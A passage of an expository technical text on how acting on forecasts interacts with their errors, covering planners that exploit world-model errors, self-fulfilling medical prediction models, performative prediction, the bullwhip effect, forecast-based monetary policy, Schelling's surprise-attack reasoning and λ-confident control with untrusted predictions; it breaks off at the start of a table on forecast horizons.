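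### How a planner exploits its own model

So far, the prediction errors have not depended on what the agent chose to do. A planner makes them worse because it compares many possible action sequences and picks the one with the best predicted score. A sequence can score well because it is good or because the model overestimates it, so picking the best score favours overestimated sequences as well as good ones.

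Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and the model's errors in scoring them are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The model is unbiased for each plan, but the plan with the highest score will on average seem about 2.5 better than it is. Searching more plans increases this overestimate, to about 3.2 for 1,000 plans.

Searching over plans with an imperfect model can still be worthwhile if the plans differ in quality. Suppose the plans' true values and the model's prediction errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 100 plans then has an average predicted value of about 3.5 and an average true value of about 1.8, compared with zero for a random plan. If the errors are three times as large, the predicted value rises to about 7.9 while the true value falls to about 0.8. Because errors usually grow along a rollout, long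 plans are more vulnerable to this overestimation than short ones.

This calculation treats errors as random, but a planner can also exploit the same systematic flaw every time. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such flaw in world models such as LeWorldModel. The planner looks for actions whose predicted final state is close to the goal in the model's compressed representation. Two states can be close in that representation even if no short sequence of actions leads from one to the other, for example because a wall separates them. The planner then favours an apparent shortcut that it can't follow in the real environment.

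Their remedy trains the model on rollouts of several steps instead of one, and trains a second network to estimate whether the agent can reach one state from another within a given number of steps. The second network's training examples come from the recordings. If the agent reached one state eight steps after another, the pair counts as reachable within ten steps but not within five. The "not within five" label can be wrong, since a shorter route may exist that nobody recorded. Success on a task with a wall rose from 53% to 84%, and the method improved on LeWorldModel in four out of five comparisons. Because the remedy combines both changes, this result alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from blocking false shortcuts.

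The choice of search method also matters. Feng and colleagues gave the same trained one-pass model to three planners for an arm-reaching task. The first sampled action sequences, kept the best and sampled again near them, and it succeeded in 35% of episodes. The other two also adjusted the intermediate predicted states directly, and they succeeded in 2% and 6%. These two planners required chaining together one-step predictions from a model trained to predict a whole sequence. They improved the score in the chained version, but the model's whole-sequence forecast for the same actions didn't improve to match.

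Replanning helps somewhat, because the agent discovers after a few steps that the shortcut isn't working. But if the model still has the flaw, the next plan may exploit it again.

### Perfect prediction was not enough

In robotics, it is tempting to blame every failure of a long plan on compounding error. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested that explanation on 16 simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. An expert needed between 16 and 53 control steps to finish them. The planner received an image of the completed task and looked for actions whose predicted results came closest to it. These are the success rates for distant goals over 20 episodes of each task:

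| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Five-step rollouts, no observation after the first (pure imagination) | 23% |
| Five-step rollouts, replanning after every step | 30% |
| Thirty-step rollouts, long enough to reach the goal, with replanning | 47% |
| Five-step rollouts, replanning, with subgoals five steps ahead | 76% |

The first three methods aimed at the same final image, and the third used as much computation as the second. Replanning removed the accumulated error in the robot's estimate of its state, but with short rollouts this raised success by only seven percentage points. Extending the rollout gave errors more steps to compound, but success still rose by 17 points.

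Alrasheed and colleagues then replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which predicts every outcome exactly. With five-step rollouts, success was 92% when the target was five steps ahead and 41% when it was twenty steps ahead. The learned model reached 40% on the twenty-step targets, so perfect prediction made almost no difference at that distance.

The trouble came from how the planner scored its plans. It predicted five steps ahead and chose the plan that brought the robot closest to the target. Some tasks require a detour, such as moving the gripper into position before grasping, so a good first move may increase the distance. If the target is far beyond the end of the rollout, good and bad plans can end at nearly the same distance from it. Better prediction can't fix either problem. The planner needs a longer rollout, a closer target or a score that measures progress along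 the route.

Prediction error did affect success in other comparisons. Making the rollout long enough to reach the target improved results less with the learned model than with the exact simulator. With thirty-step rollouts and six times the computation, pure imagination succeeded in 36% of episodes and replanning in 52%, so observations helped about twice as much as with short rollouts. In an earlier, smaller comparison, a planner with nearby subgoals but an untrained model succeeded in fewer than 1% of episodes.

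The 76% depends on subgoals taken from an expert's successful run of the same episode, which a robot wouldn't normally have. The result shows that a model with a short useful range can guide a long task if something else divides it into short stretches. How to choose subgoals without an expert remains an open problem.

Alrasheed and colleagues also tried limiting the planner to eight action sequences proposed by a robot policy trained on images and written instructions. The world model, again using subgoals, picked one of the eight. Success rose from 65% to 77%. On tasks with new objects or movements, success stayed near zero because all the proposals were poor.

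### Does a more accurate model plan better?

Developers usually train and compare world models by how well they predict the next step. Alrasheed and colleagues found that making the predictor 81 times larger improved its predictions but did not extend the distance over which the model could reliably distinguish an expert's actions from random ones. Feng and colleagues halved the 15-step prediction error on a block-pushing task, but the success rate of plans carried out without new observations rose only from 28% to 29%. When the error fell by 96% on an arm-reaching task, the success rate rose from 64% to 97%.

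Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, found a case in which the order reversed. Singh reproduced LeWorldModel on a simple task in which a point moves between two rooms joined by a door, and compared the released model with two of Singh's own. The one-step errors below are scaled so that a forecast of no movement scores 1. Near goals are places that a recorded run reached 25 frames later, and far goals are places it reached 100 frames later.

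| One-step error | Near goals, 50 steps | Far goals, 50 steps | Far goals, 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| 0.410 (released model) | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | 18% | 0% | 2% |

Success rose with accuracy for near goals, but the least accurate model was by far the best for far goals. With 50 steps, the two more accurate models finished farther from the goal on average than random actions did, because they tended to overshoot. More time helped the least accurate model a great deal and the others very little.

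The planner's rollouts covered 25 frames, long enough to reach the near goals but only a quarter of the way to the far ones. The same mismatch made planning fail with the perfect simulator. It may explain why accuracy stopped helping, but not why the least accurate model did so well. Singh suggests that an accurate model may give the planner a sharper preference for extreme actions, but did not test this.

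The experiment also can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of input length, because the least accurate model used one past frame as input and the other two used three. Each success rate comes from 50 episodes, and Singh trained each model only once. The gap on far goals is too large to be due to a chance selection of episodes, but the differences on near goals could be. The results are therefore weak evidence that accuracy harms long-range planning, but they show that choosing a model by its one-step error can pick the wrong one. A developer can avoid that mistake by testing each model with the planner, rollout length and goal distance it will be used with.

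## What happens when acting on a forecast changes what was forecast?

People usually test a forecast by comparing it with what happened later. This comparison can mislead when the agent acts on the forecast and changes the outcome. A correct warning may then look like a false alarm, and a harmful forecast may look accurate.

### Evidence that prevention erases

Suppose an agent receives 100 warnings, intervenes every time, and every intervention works. The record shows 100 non-events. The agent prevented 90 events if 90 of the warnings were true, but intervened unnecessarily 90 times if only 10 were. Because the record is the same in both cases, it can't be used to tell which is more likely, and handling a thousand more warnings in the same way would not help.

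Real interventions sometimes fail, and the agent can use the failures to estimate how many warnings were true. If it knows that its intervention prevents 80% of events, it can estimate that about 90 warnings were true after 18 failures, or about 10 after 2 failures. But the agent often has to learn how well the intervention works from the same record. It would also expect 18 failures if 20 warnings were true and the intervention prevented only 10% of events.

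Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe how this could happen in a hospital. A model predicts which patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, will develop low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give those patients fluids and hydrocortisone, and their blood pressure does not fall. Anyone who then compares predictions with outcomes will conclude that the model exaggerates the risk. More effective treatment makes the model look less accurate, so the hospital may abandon a model that helps patients.

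Balcarcel and colleagues suggest recording how often doctors follow the model's advice, because a model that appears inaccurate could be succeeding if doctors usually follow it. The same pattern could also come from false alarms, as the 100 warnings show. Compliance records show which patients were treated, but not what would have happened to them without treatment.

Preventing a predicted outcome erases less evidence about the forecast when the outcome varies by degree and the agent knows how strong its action is. In the scalar system, the deviation that remains after an agent offsets a predicted disturbance is its forecast error. A bather who hears the kitchen tap, turns up the heat and finds the water 2 degrees too warm has learned that the predicted drop in temperature was 2 degrees too large. If the bather is also unsure how strongly the shower tap affects the temperature, the error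 could come from that estimate or from the forecast.

### How can an agent keep testing its forecasts?

An agent can test its forecasts by recording them for a while without acting on them. If 90 of 100 warnings come true, the forecasts are good, but the agent has allowed 90 events that it might have prevented. The test also doesn't show whether the intervention works. It ends once the agent starts to act, so the forecasts may later become less accurate without anyone noticing.

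An agent can keep testing its forecasts by withholding action on a random sample of warnings. Suppose it does nothing about 10 of the 100 warnings, chosen at random. It should see about nine events if 90% of warnings are true and about one if 10% are. The standard error is about 9.5 percentage points in either case, which is small enough to tell these two possibilities apart. Telling 60% from 50% is much harder, since even with 100 withheld interventions the standard error is 5 points. Comparing the withheld cases with the rest also shows how well the intervention works.

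Ignoring some warnings shows how reliable they are only if the ignored ones are chosen at random. If doctors decide which warnings to ignore, they will tend to ignore those they already doubt, and the warnings will look less reliable than they are. Ignoring warnings does the most harm when the forecasts are good, because more of the ignored warnings come true. An agent can hardly justify this test when the warnings are of an irreversible catastrophe.

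In medicine, researchers can randomise whole hospitals or wards instead of individual warnings. They give the model to some and not others, then compare how the patients fare. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend such cluster-randomised trials but warn that they are often expensive, complicated or unethical. A trial can also take several years, and by then the patients and treatments may have changed so much that the model is out of date.

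A gentler method is to offset only part of each predicted disturbance. If the agent offsets 90%, the remaining tenth adds only 1% of the disturbance's square to the squared deviation. If the fraction is constant, though, the agent can't tell whether a small remaining deviation means that the disturbance was weak or that the action was strong. It can separate the two by varying the fraction at random, because only the effect of the action changes with the fraction. Halving the size of these variations cuts the squared deviation they add to a quarter, but the agent then needs four times as many observations for the same precision.

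Statistical corrections can replace some of this experimenting. Balcarcel and colleagues discuss models that predict a patient's outcome under each possible treatment. These models ideally learn from randomised trials. If they learn from ordinary hospital records, they rely on those records including everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, which leaves the model less data to learn from. If doctors act on every warning, there are no uninfluenced outcomes left to weight more heavily.

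### A harmful forecast that looks accurate

Acting on a forecast can also make it come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary medical centre that treats all its end-stage cancer patients with radiotherapy to ease their symptoms. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour was growing before treatment, and it stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours because they usually die sooner. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefited.

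Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and that these numbers survive for six months:

| | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour |
|---|---|---|
| With radiotherapy | 70 | 50 |
| Without radiotherapy | 70 | 30 |

Before the centre used the model, it treated everyone and 120 patients survived. Afterwards 100 survive, so the new policy costs 20 lives.

Researchers often judge such a model by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the model predicts a better outcome for a randomly chosen survivor than for a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. In this example, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the patients with the worse prognosis now do even worse, which makes survivors easier to distinguish from non-survivors. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful policies could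 raise the AUC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects.

A helpful model can look worse after deployment. Suppose a model divides patients into two equal groups, and without treatment 40% of the high-risk group and 10% of the low-risk group would have a heart attack. If doctors use the model to treat the high-risk patients and their rate falls to 15%, the model's AUC drops from 0.70 to 0.56. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw a model that was preventing 25 heart attacks per 100 high-risk patients.

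Van Amsterdam and colleagues show how to interpret a change in the AUC in a simple setting. Before deployment, doctors treated either everyone or no one. The model then divides patients into two groups and changes the treatment of one of them, while the mix of patients stays the same. Their results reduce to this:

| Group whose treatment changed | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|
| Worse prognosis | Harm | Benefit |
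| Better prognosis | Benefit | Harm |

They propose this only for checking whether a model that a hospital deployed without a proper trial has already caused harm. For new models, they too recommend cluster-randomised trials.

Calibration, the other common test, compares predicted with actual survival rates, so it would have picked up the change in the cancer example. The model was calibrated before deployment, but afterwards only 30% of the patients with fast-growing tumours survived instead of the predicted 50%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old data remains calibrated after deployment only if it has changed nothing that matters. For each group of patients,

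change in survival = change in treatment × effect of treatment

If the model's predictions still match the outcomes after deployment, survival hasn't changed, so either the treatment stayed the same or changing it had no effect on that group. A model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment was therefore useless for treatment decisions, although it could still help a family plan.

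The warning disappears if the centre retrains the model. The new version is calibrated, since it predicts 30% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and 30% survive. But it leads to the same decisions, and no one will be able to detect the 20 avoidable deaths from later data.

Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate the same process with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. Their hypothetical model gives a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO below 10%, so the patient goes without it and dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts 0%. If ECMO later improves enough to save these patients, the hospital won't find out.

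Acting on a forecast can also prevent people from learning when it makes no difference to the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* includes cases in which acting on a prediction affects only how the predicted outcome comes about. If doctors stop treating a patient who would have died anyway, the record looks the same as it would if treatment could have saved the patient.

### When does repeated retraining settle?

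The retrained cancer model is performatively stable, a term from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For instance, a bank that predicts a borrower will default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on those data gives the same model.

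In the simplest case, the forecast is a single number θ and the average outcome is μ + εθ, where ε measures how strongly the forecast shifts the outcome. Fitting the forecast to the latest data gives

θ(next) = μ + εθ

This has the same form as the scalar system, with ε as the growth factor. If μ = 1 and ε = 0.5, forecasts that start at 0 go to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and approach 2. If ε is greater than 1, each forecast is further from the stable value than the one before.

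Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles at a single stable point in a much wider class of problems if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the largest shift in the distribution of outcomes per unit of change in the model. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, so a large γ means the data firmly determine the best model. β is the largest rate at which the slope of the loss can change as either the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance at least a thousandfold. For squared error in the one-number case, γ equals β, so the condition is that ε is below 1.

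The proof also assumes that the same model always leads to the same distribution of outcomes. That assumption would fail in the shower, where the outcome depends on earlier turns of the tap as well as the latest one. The curvature is essential too. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a straight-line loss in which retraining alternates between 1 and −1 for ever, however small ε is.

In another of their examples, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below ½ and 0 otherwise, so there is no stable point. A hospital would face this problem if it treated patients whenever their predicted risk was at least ½ and the treatment always worked. The model predicts a high risk, doctors treat the patients, and nobody falls ill. The retrained model then predicts no risk, doctors stop treating, and everyone falls ill. The next version predicts a high risk again. A forecast of ½ has the smallest squared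 error, but it is still off by ½ every time.

A stable forecast doesn't always have the smallest possible prediction error. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. When μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable forecast gives a 75% chance of heads, and heads come up 75% of the time. A forecast of 83% has a slightly smaller average squared error, although heads then come up only 77% of the time. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. Under some extra assumptions, the distance between the stable model and the one with the smallest error is at most proportional to ε, which measures the forecast's influence, so the two are close when that influence is small.

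*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that retraining can lead to the worst model available when the influence is larger. Suppose a bus company can choose any level of service s from 0 to 1. The service costs ½s² a year and earns s times the demand, and demand adjusts to 0.75s. Each year the company measures demand and sets service equal to it, which would maximize profit if demand stayed the same. Starting from full service, it cuts the level to 0.75, then 0.56, and eventually almost to zero, because each year's level is 0.75 times the last. The company then correctly predicts that nobody wants the bus, but it makes no profit, whereas full service would have earned 0.25 every year.

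The loss function in these results may also leave out what people care about most. The retrained cancer model is stable and calibrated, but prediction error doesn't measure how many patients died because they went untreated.

### Forecasting another forecaster

The outcome can also depend on other agents' forecasts. Managers at Procter & Gamble noticed that parents bought its Pampers nappies at a fairly constant rate, while shops' orders to wholesalers varied much more and wholesalers' orders to the company varied more still. They named this the bullwhip effect. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) identify four sources: how firms interpret changes in demand, competition for scarce supplies, ordering in batches and price changes.

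Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, calculated how much comes from forecasting and delivery delays. In their model, a retailer forecasts demand as the average of the last p periods. An order takes L periods to arrive, so the retailer aims to have L times the forecast in stock or on order. Each new order replaces what customers have just bought and adds any change in this target. *The Bullwhip Effect*, a book chapter by the same researchers, writes the order as

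order = (1 + L/p) × latest demand − (L/p) × the demand that drops out of the average

Suppose L = 4, p = 10, and demand is normally 100 a day but rises to 110 for one day. The average goes up by 1 and the target by 4, so the retailer orders 114. Ten days later, that day drops out of the average, and the retailer orders 96.

If demand in one period is unrelated to demand in another, the variance of orders, divided by the variance of demand, is at least

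(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

With a lead time of L = 4 periods and a forecast that averages demand over the last p = 10 periods, the variance of the retailer's orders is 2.12 times the variance of customer demand. Doubling the lead time to 8 raises this ratio to 3.88, while averaging over 40 periods with the original lead time lowers it to 1.22. These ratios are exact if the retailer holds no safety stock, and minimums otherwise. The model lets the retailer return surplus stock at no cost, but simulations suggest that this makes little difference.

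The effect multiplies when each firm forecasts from the orders of the firm below it. Under the formula Simchi-Levi gives for such chains in *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information*, three stages like this one multiply the variance by at least 2.12³, or about 9.5. If every firm uses the retailer's own forecast instead, the figure falls to about 6.3. The variance still grows because the long total lead time amplifies changes in the forecast.

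Updating the forecast is a mistake in this example because demand has a constant average, so the retailer is reacting to noise, as the experimenter did with Deming's funnel. If the retailer kept its target fixed, it would order exactly what customers bought, and the ratio would be 1. When demand is positively correlated from one period to the next, recent sales do help predict future demand, and the same forecasting method causes less amplification.

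Smoother orders are not always better, either. In *Order volatility and supply chain costs*, Chen and Samroengraja studied a factory that supplies several shops and can save on transport by sending larger loads. They found that a policy of smoothing the shops' orders didn't necessarily reduce total costs.

When shops compete for scarce supplies, their forecasts of a shortage come closer to being self-fulfilling. Suppose shops need 100 units, the factory has 80, and it shares them in proportion to orders. Each shop expects to receive 80% of what it orders, so it orders 25% more than it needs. Total orders rise to 125, the factory can now fill only 64% of them, and the shops have a reason to inflate their orders again. Each still receives the same number of units, but the factory mistakes the inflated orders for growing demand and may expand to meet it.

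### How far ahead should a central bank look?

A central bank has good reason to act on forecasts, because interest rates affect the economy slowly. But firms and households also try to predict what the bank will do, and their expectations affect prices and spending. In *The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty* (1999), Levin, Wieland and Williams tested interest-rate rules in four models estimated from American data and one small theoretical model. The rules set the interest rate according to forecast inflation and, in many cases, the previous rate and the output gap (the difference between actual and potential output).

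Some of these rules cause indeterminacy, meaning more than one stable course of the economy is consistent with people's expectations. Inflation and output can then jump in response to what economists call sunspots, which are random events unrelated to economic conditions. Indeterminacy differs from instability because the economy returns towards its normal state after each jump.

A good policy rule prevents inflation expectations from jumping for no reason. Under such a rule, the economy would have to move ever further from normal to justify a sudden rise in expected inflation, so people have no reason to expect one. Levin and colleagues explain that an extremely strong response to expected inflation removes this check. The economy then returns to normal from any starting point, so many different expectations can be self-fulfilling.

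Longer horizons make indeterminacy more common because they weaken the connection between present inflation and the bank's response. Suppose the bank in the small model responds only to forecast inflation. With a one-quarter forecast, indeterminacy arises only if the bank raises the real interest rate by more than about 26 points for each point of predicted excess inflation, which no bank would do. With a two-quarter forecast, it arises however strongly the bank responds, unless the bank also keeps the interest rate close to its previous value. With a four-year horizon, nearly every rule tested that did not respond to the output gap caused indeterminacy in four of the five models. The exception was the model with the most persistent inflation, in which present inflation is a good guide to inflation several years later.

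Levin and colleagues also examined ten forecast-based rules from earlier research. Only two avoided indeterminacy in all five models, and both used forecasts of no more than a year ahead. The five rules with horizons of two years or more each failed to avoid indeterminacy in at least two models.

The rules that worked well across the models responded to the current output gap and to forecasts of four-quarter average inflation no more than a year ahead, and they changed the interest rate gradually. Levin and colleagues designed such a rule for one of the estimated models and tested it in the others. Its loss, a weighted sum of the variances of inflation and output, was never more than 70% above that of the best comparable rule using only current and past data. The bank still made its forecasts with the correct model in this test, so the result shows that the rule can tolerate poorly chosen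 settings but doesn't show whether it can tolerate poor forecasts.

In the four estimated models, robust rules worked best when they looked no more than four quarters ahead. The usual argument for forecasting is that the horizon should match the delay before policy takes effect. That would seem to justify looking up to two years ahead, since a change in the interest rate had its greatest effect on inflation after three to nine quarters. Even with the best horizons, the robust rules usually reduced the loss by less than 10% compared with simple rules based on current and past data. Current inflation and output already contain most of the information the bank needs in these models.

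All five models assume that people form the best possible expectations given how the economy works. The warning about indeterminacy depends on that assumption, and real households may not coordinate on a sunspot so neatly. The finding that forecasting brings only a small gain depends on it less, because Levin and colleagues cite a similar result from a model in which people base their expectations on the past.

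### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Two sides' forecasts of each other's actions are most dangerous when either can act first and neither can undo the result. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could reason their way into a war that neither wanted. Each might fear an attack, fear that the other feared one too, and conclude that the other was therefore more likely to strike first. Schelling examined whether this reasoning could multiply a small initial probability of attack.

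A simple calculation shows what the multiplication would require. Suppose each side has a basic probability b of attacking for other reasons, such as a false missile warning. Suppose also that each additional point of probability that it assigns to an attack by the other side raises its own probability by m points. If both sides forecast each other correctly, the probability p satisfies

p = b + m·p, so p = b / (1 − m)

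If b is 2%, the probability of attack is 4% when m is 0.5 and 20% when m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the fear keeps growing until attack is certain. The rule is the same as for retraining, with m in place of ε.

But rational players need not respond to fear so smoothly. Suppose a side loses 100 if it is struck first, 20 if it strikes first, and nothing if there is peace. It should then attack only if it thinks the probability of being attacked is above 20%. If both sides know this and the basic probability of attack is 2%, both can safely wait, and the fear doesn't multiply. But if each is convinced that the other will attack, both should strike, and both forecasts come true. Correct forecasts are consistent with both peace and war, much as they can be with several paths of the economy under an indeterminate interest-rate rule. A gradual build-up of fear requires something more, such as uncertainty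 about how much risk the other side will accept before it strikes.

The more a side gains by striking first, the more dangerous the situation is. In a passage in *Thomas C. Schelling’s “Strategy of Conflict”*, Schelling warns that too great a capacity for surprise attack may lead an enemy to strike first to avoid being disarmed. Strategists therefore favoured missiles in underground silos and on submarines, which could survive an attack and so left the other side less to gain from one. If striking first leads to a loss of 90 instead of 20 in the example above, a side should wait unless it thinks an attack is more than 90% likely.

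Better evidence about the other side's intentions would also help. Schelling mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's paradoxical suggestion that a country might want to give foreign spies immunity from prosecution, since they may be the only people who can convince its enemy that it isn't preparing to attack. That evidence has to arrive before either side acts, because a country that strikes first will never find out whether the attack it feared was coming.

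## How much weight should a controller give to its forecasts?

Agents often don't know how closely their forecasts match events, although the earlier formula for the best size of an action assumed that they do. A country that cannot test its forecast of an attack is an extreme case. A more ordinary one is a heating controller that gets its forecasts from a neural network with no indication of how reliable they are.

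Engineers want one guarantee for when the forecasts are right and another for when they are wrong. Both use the competitive ratio, which is the controller's total cost divided by the lowest cost possible with full knowledge of the future. Lower ratios are better, and 1 is perfect. Consistency is the worst ratio when the forecasts are exactly right, and robustness is the worst ratio however wrong they are.

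Relying more on a forecast usually improves the result if the forecast is right, but increases the possible loss if it is wrong. For example, a skier who doesn't know how many days they will ski must decide when to stop renting skis and buy a pair. Without a forecast, they can buy once the rent paid equals the purchase price, which guarantees that they spend at most twice the lowest possible cost. One algorithm that uses a forecast of the number of days lowers that limit to 1.5 times if the forecast is right, but raises it to 3 times if it is wrong.

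### λ-confident control

Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions*, brought this approach to control. They assume a linear system that the controller knows exactly, and a cost that adds up the squares of the deviations and of the actions. The controller receives forecasts of all the disturbances at the start. For the scalar system with a = 1, where deviations persist, their rule is

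u(t) = −k·x(t) − λ·k·[ŵ(t) + f·ŵ(t+1) + f²·ŵ(t+2) + …]

The first term is ordinary feedback on the observed state, and k is the gain that would be best without disturbances. The bracket adds up the forecast disturbances, each discounted by a factor of f = 1 − k for every step it lies ahead, because the controller will have more chances to deal with a distant disturbance. λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the controller relies on the forecasts.

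If deviations and actions are penalized equally (λ = 1), k is about 0.62 and f about 0.38. The controller then responds to a disturbance of 10 forecast for the present step with an action of −6.2. If the disturbance is forecast for one step later, the immediate action is −2.4, and for two steps later it is −0.9.

Suppose the state is on target, a disturbance of 10 arrives in the present step and nothing follows. A controller with perfect foresight acts with −6.2 and lets feedback remove the remaining 3.8, for a total cost of 61.8. If the controller has a forecast ŵ for this step only, an exact formula that Li and colleagues take from earlier work gives its cost as

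61.8 + (10 − λ·ŵ)²

The table compares a good forecast with one that gets the direction wrong. Competitive ratios are in brackets.

| λ | Forecast of 10 | Forecast of −10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 161.8 (2.6) | 161.8 (2.6) |
| 0.5 | 86.8 (1.4) | 286.8 (4.6) |
| 1 | 61.8 (1.0) | 461.8 (7.5) |

With λ = 1 and exact forecasts, the controller takes the same actions as one that knew the future, so its ratio is 1. But the ratio has no upper limit when the forecasts are wrong. A forecast of −100 would raise it to 197, and even with λ = 0.5 the same forecast would raise it to 59.

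With λ = 0, the controller ignores its forecasts, so a bad one does no harm. Larger disturbances raise its cost, but they also raise the cost under perfect foresight. In this system, the controller's cost never exceeds about 3.6 times the cost under perfect foresight, whatever the disturbances are. The drawback is that its cost is 161.8 even when using a perfect forecast would have reduced it to 61.8.

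The best λ depends on more than the size of the forecast error. Like the forecast of −10, a forecast of 30 is wrong by 20. But it has the right direction, so λ = 0.5 lowers the cost to 86.8, and λ = 1/3 would be perfect.

### The combined guarantee

For any fixed λ, Li and colleagues prove that the competitive ratio is at most

1 + 2h · min{ λ²·ε/OPT + (1 − λ)²/C, 1/C + λ²·S/OPT }

OPT is the cost with perfect foresight, and h and C are constants that depend on the system and the costs. The forecast error ε is a sum of squares in which errors are weighted by how much they would change the controller's actions. S is the same sum, computed from the forecasts instead of the errors.

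If the forecasts are perfect, ε is zero and the first expression reduces to (1 − λ)²/C. Moving λ from 0 to 0.5 then removes three-quarters of the avoidable cost; in the table, the excess over 61.8 falls from 100 to 25. If the forecasts are very wrong, the second expression is smaller than the first. It doesn't contain ε, but it grows with the size of the forecasts, so it gives a fixed limit only if their size is bounded.

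A simpler controller does very well if judged only on consistency and robustness. It relies fully on the forecasts until their total error passes a threshold, then ignores them permanently. With a tiny threshold, its consistency is 1 and its robustness is nearly as good as that of the best controller without forecasts. Li and colleagues call it unsatisfying because a single small error makes it discard forecasts that are still useful. Consistency and robustness describe only the two extremes of forecast quality, and most real forecasts fall between them.

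### Learning λ from past errors

A controller that doesn't know the quality of its forecasts can estimate λ as it goes. The self-tuning version by Li and colleagues picks, at every step, the λ that would have worked best so far. If each forecast covers only the present step, this is

λ = (sum of w·ŵ) / (sum of ŵ²)

where the sums run over all past steps. If disturbances have turned out half as large as predicted, λ is 0.5. If they have been unrelated to the forecasts, λ is close to zero.

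The bound on the competitive ratio becomes 1 + 2h·ε/(OPT + C·ε), plus a term for how much the disturbances and forecasts vary. As ε grows, the part that depends on it levels off at 2h/C, which is also the limit for a controller that ignores its forecasts, whereas with a fixed λ it grows in proportion to ε.

In simulations of a robot following a path and of a charging station for electric cars, the self-tuning controller did almost as well as a controller with the best fixed λ at each level of forecast error. It also worked on a pole balanced on a moving cart, a nonlinear system, although it used a linear approximation. The disturbance in the cart test was a constant force, which made λ easy to learn.

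The bound's weak point is its extra term, which is proportional to the squared total variation divided by OPT. If the disturbances and forecasts keep changing, the total variation can grow in proportion to the length of the run. Its square then grows faster than OPT, so the bound guarantees nothing useful for a long run.

The rule responds slowly when forecast accuracy changes, because it gives old evidence as much weight as new. Suppose every disturbance has size 1, and the forecasts are right for 100 steps and then always have the wrong sign. After ten wrong forecasts, λ is still 90/110, or 0.82. The forecast errors then add about 3.3 to the cost at each step, compared with 1 for a controller that ignores the forecasts. It takes 100 wrong forecasts to bring λ down to zero.

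*Learning-Augmented Control* (Li, 2025) replaces this rule with one that moves λ a little after each error, in the direction that would have made the error smaller. With the step size from Li's experiments, seven wrong forecasts lower λ from 1 to 0 in the same example. Learning is slower when the forecasts cover several steps, because the controller has to wait until it can check them all. The new bound has no term for variation, and the method extends to nonlinear systems with limits on states and actions. Li notes that a fixed λ may fail to keep such systems stable.

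For linear systems, Li gives a lower bound that matches the guarantee up to a constant factor. The theorem is stated for all controllers, but the proof considers only those that scale their forecasts by a factor λ. Both learning rules also use the best single λ in hindsight as their benchmark. If forecasts are right during one half of the run and have the wrong sign during the other, that λ may be zero, even though a controller that could distinguish the two halves would do much better.

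Li tested the new learning rule on a simulated robot whose forecasts were perfect in the first and last thirds of a run. In the middle third, an attack introduced large errors in two of every five steps. Ordinary MPC, which relied fully on the forecasts, had very high costs. With the learning rule, λ fell almost to zero during the attack, and the controller had the lowest total cost of the four tested.

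*Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control* (2022) describes an earlier method in which λ can only fall. This stops a controller from returning to an unreliable source, but a temporary fault then permanently reduces the benefit of good advice.

A controller with several forecasting methods can choose among them. *Self-Adaptive Learning and Model Predictive Control for Tracking Unknown Dynamics* (2026) describes a controller that picks a method at random, with probabilities based on each method's past errors. The limit on its extra cost is the sum of a term that depends on the best single method's errors and a term that becomes negligible per step in a long run. If every available method forecasts badly, choosing among them doesn't help much.

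### How far ahead should it look?

Choosing a controller's horizon is also a choice about how much to rely on forecasts, because the controller acts as if there will be no disturbances beyond the horizon. Researchers usually measure the effect by regret, which is the controller's cost minus the cost with perfect foresight.

Looking further ahead helps when forecasts are exact, but Yu, Shi and colleagues (2020) prove in *The Power of Predictions in Online Control* that the gain from each further step falls exponentially. The second column below applies their formula to the scalar example, with independent disturbances of variance 1. In the third column, the controller still relies fully on its forecasts, but they have independent errors whose standard deviation is 0.4 for the present step and doubles with each step ahead.

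| Steps forecast | Cost per step, exact forecasts | Cost per step, worsening forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
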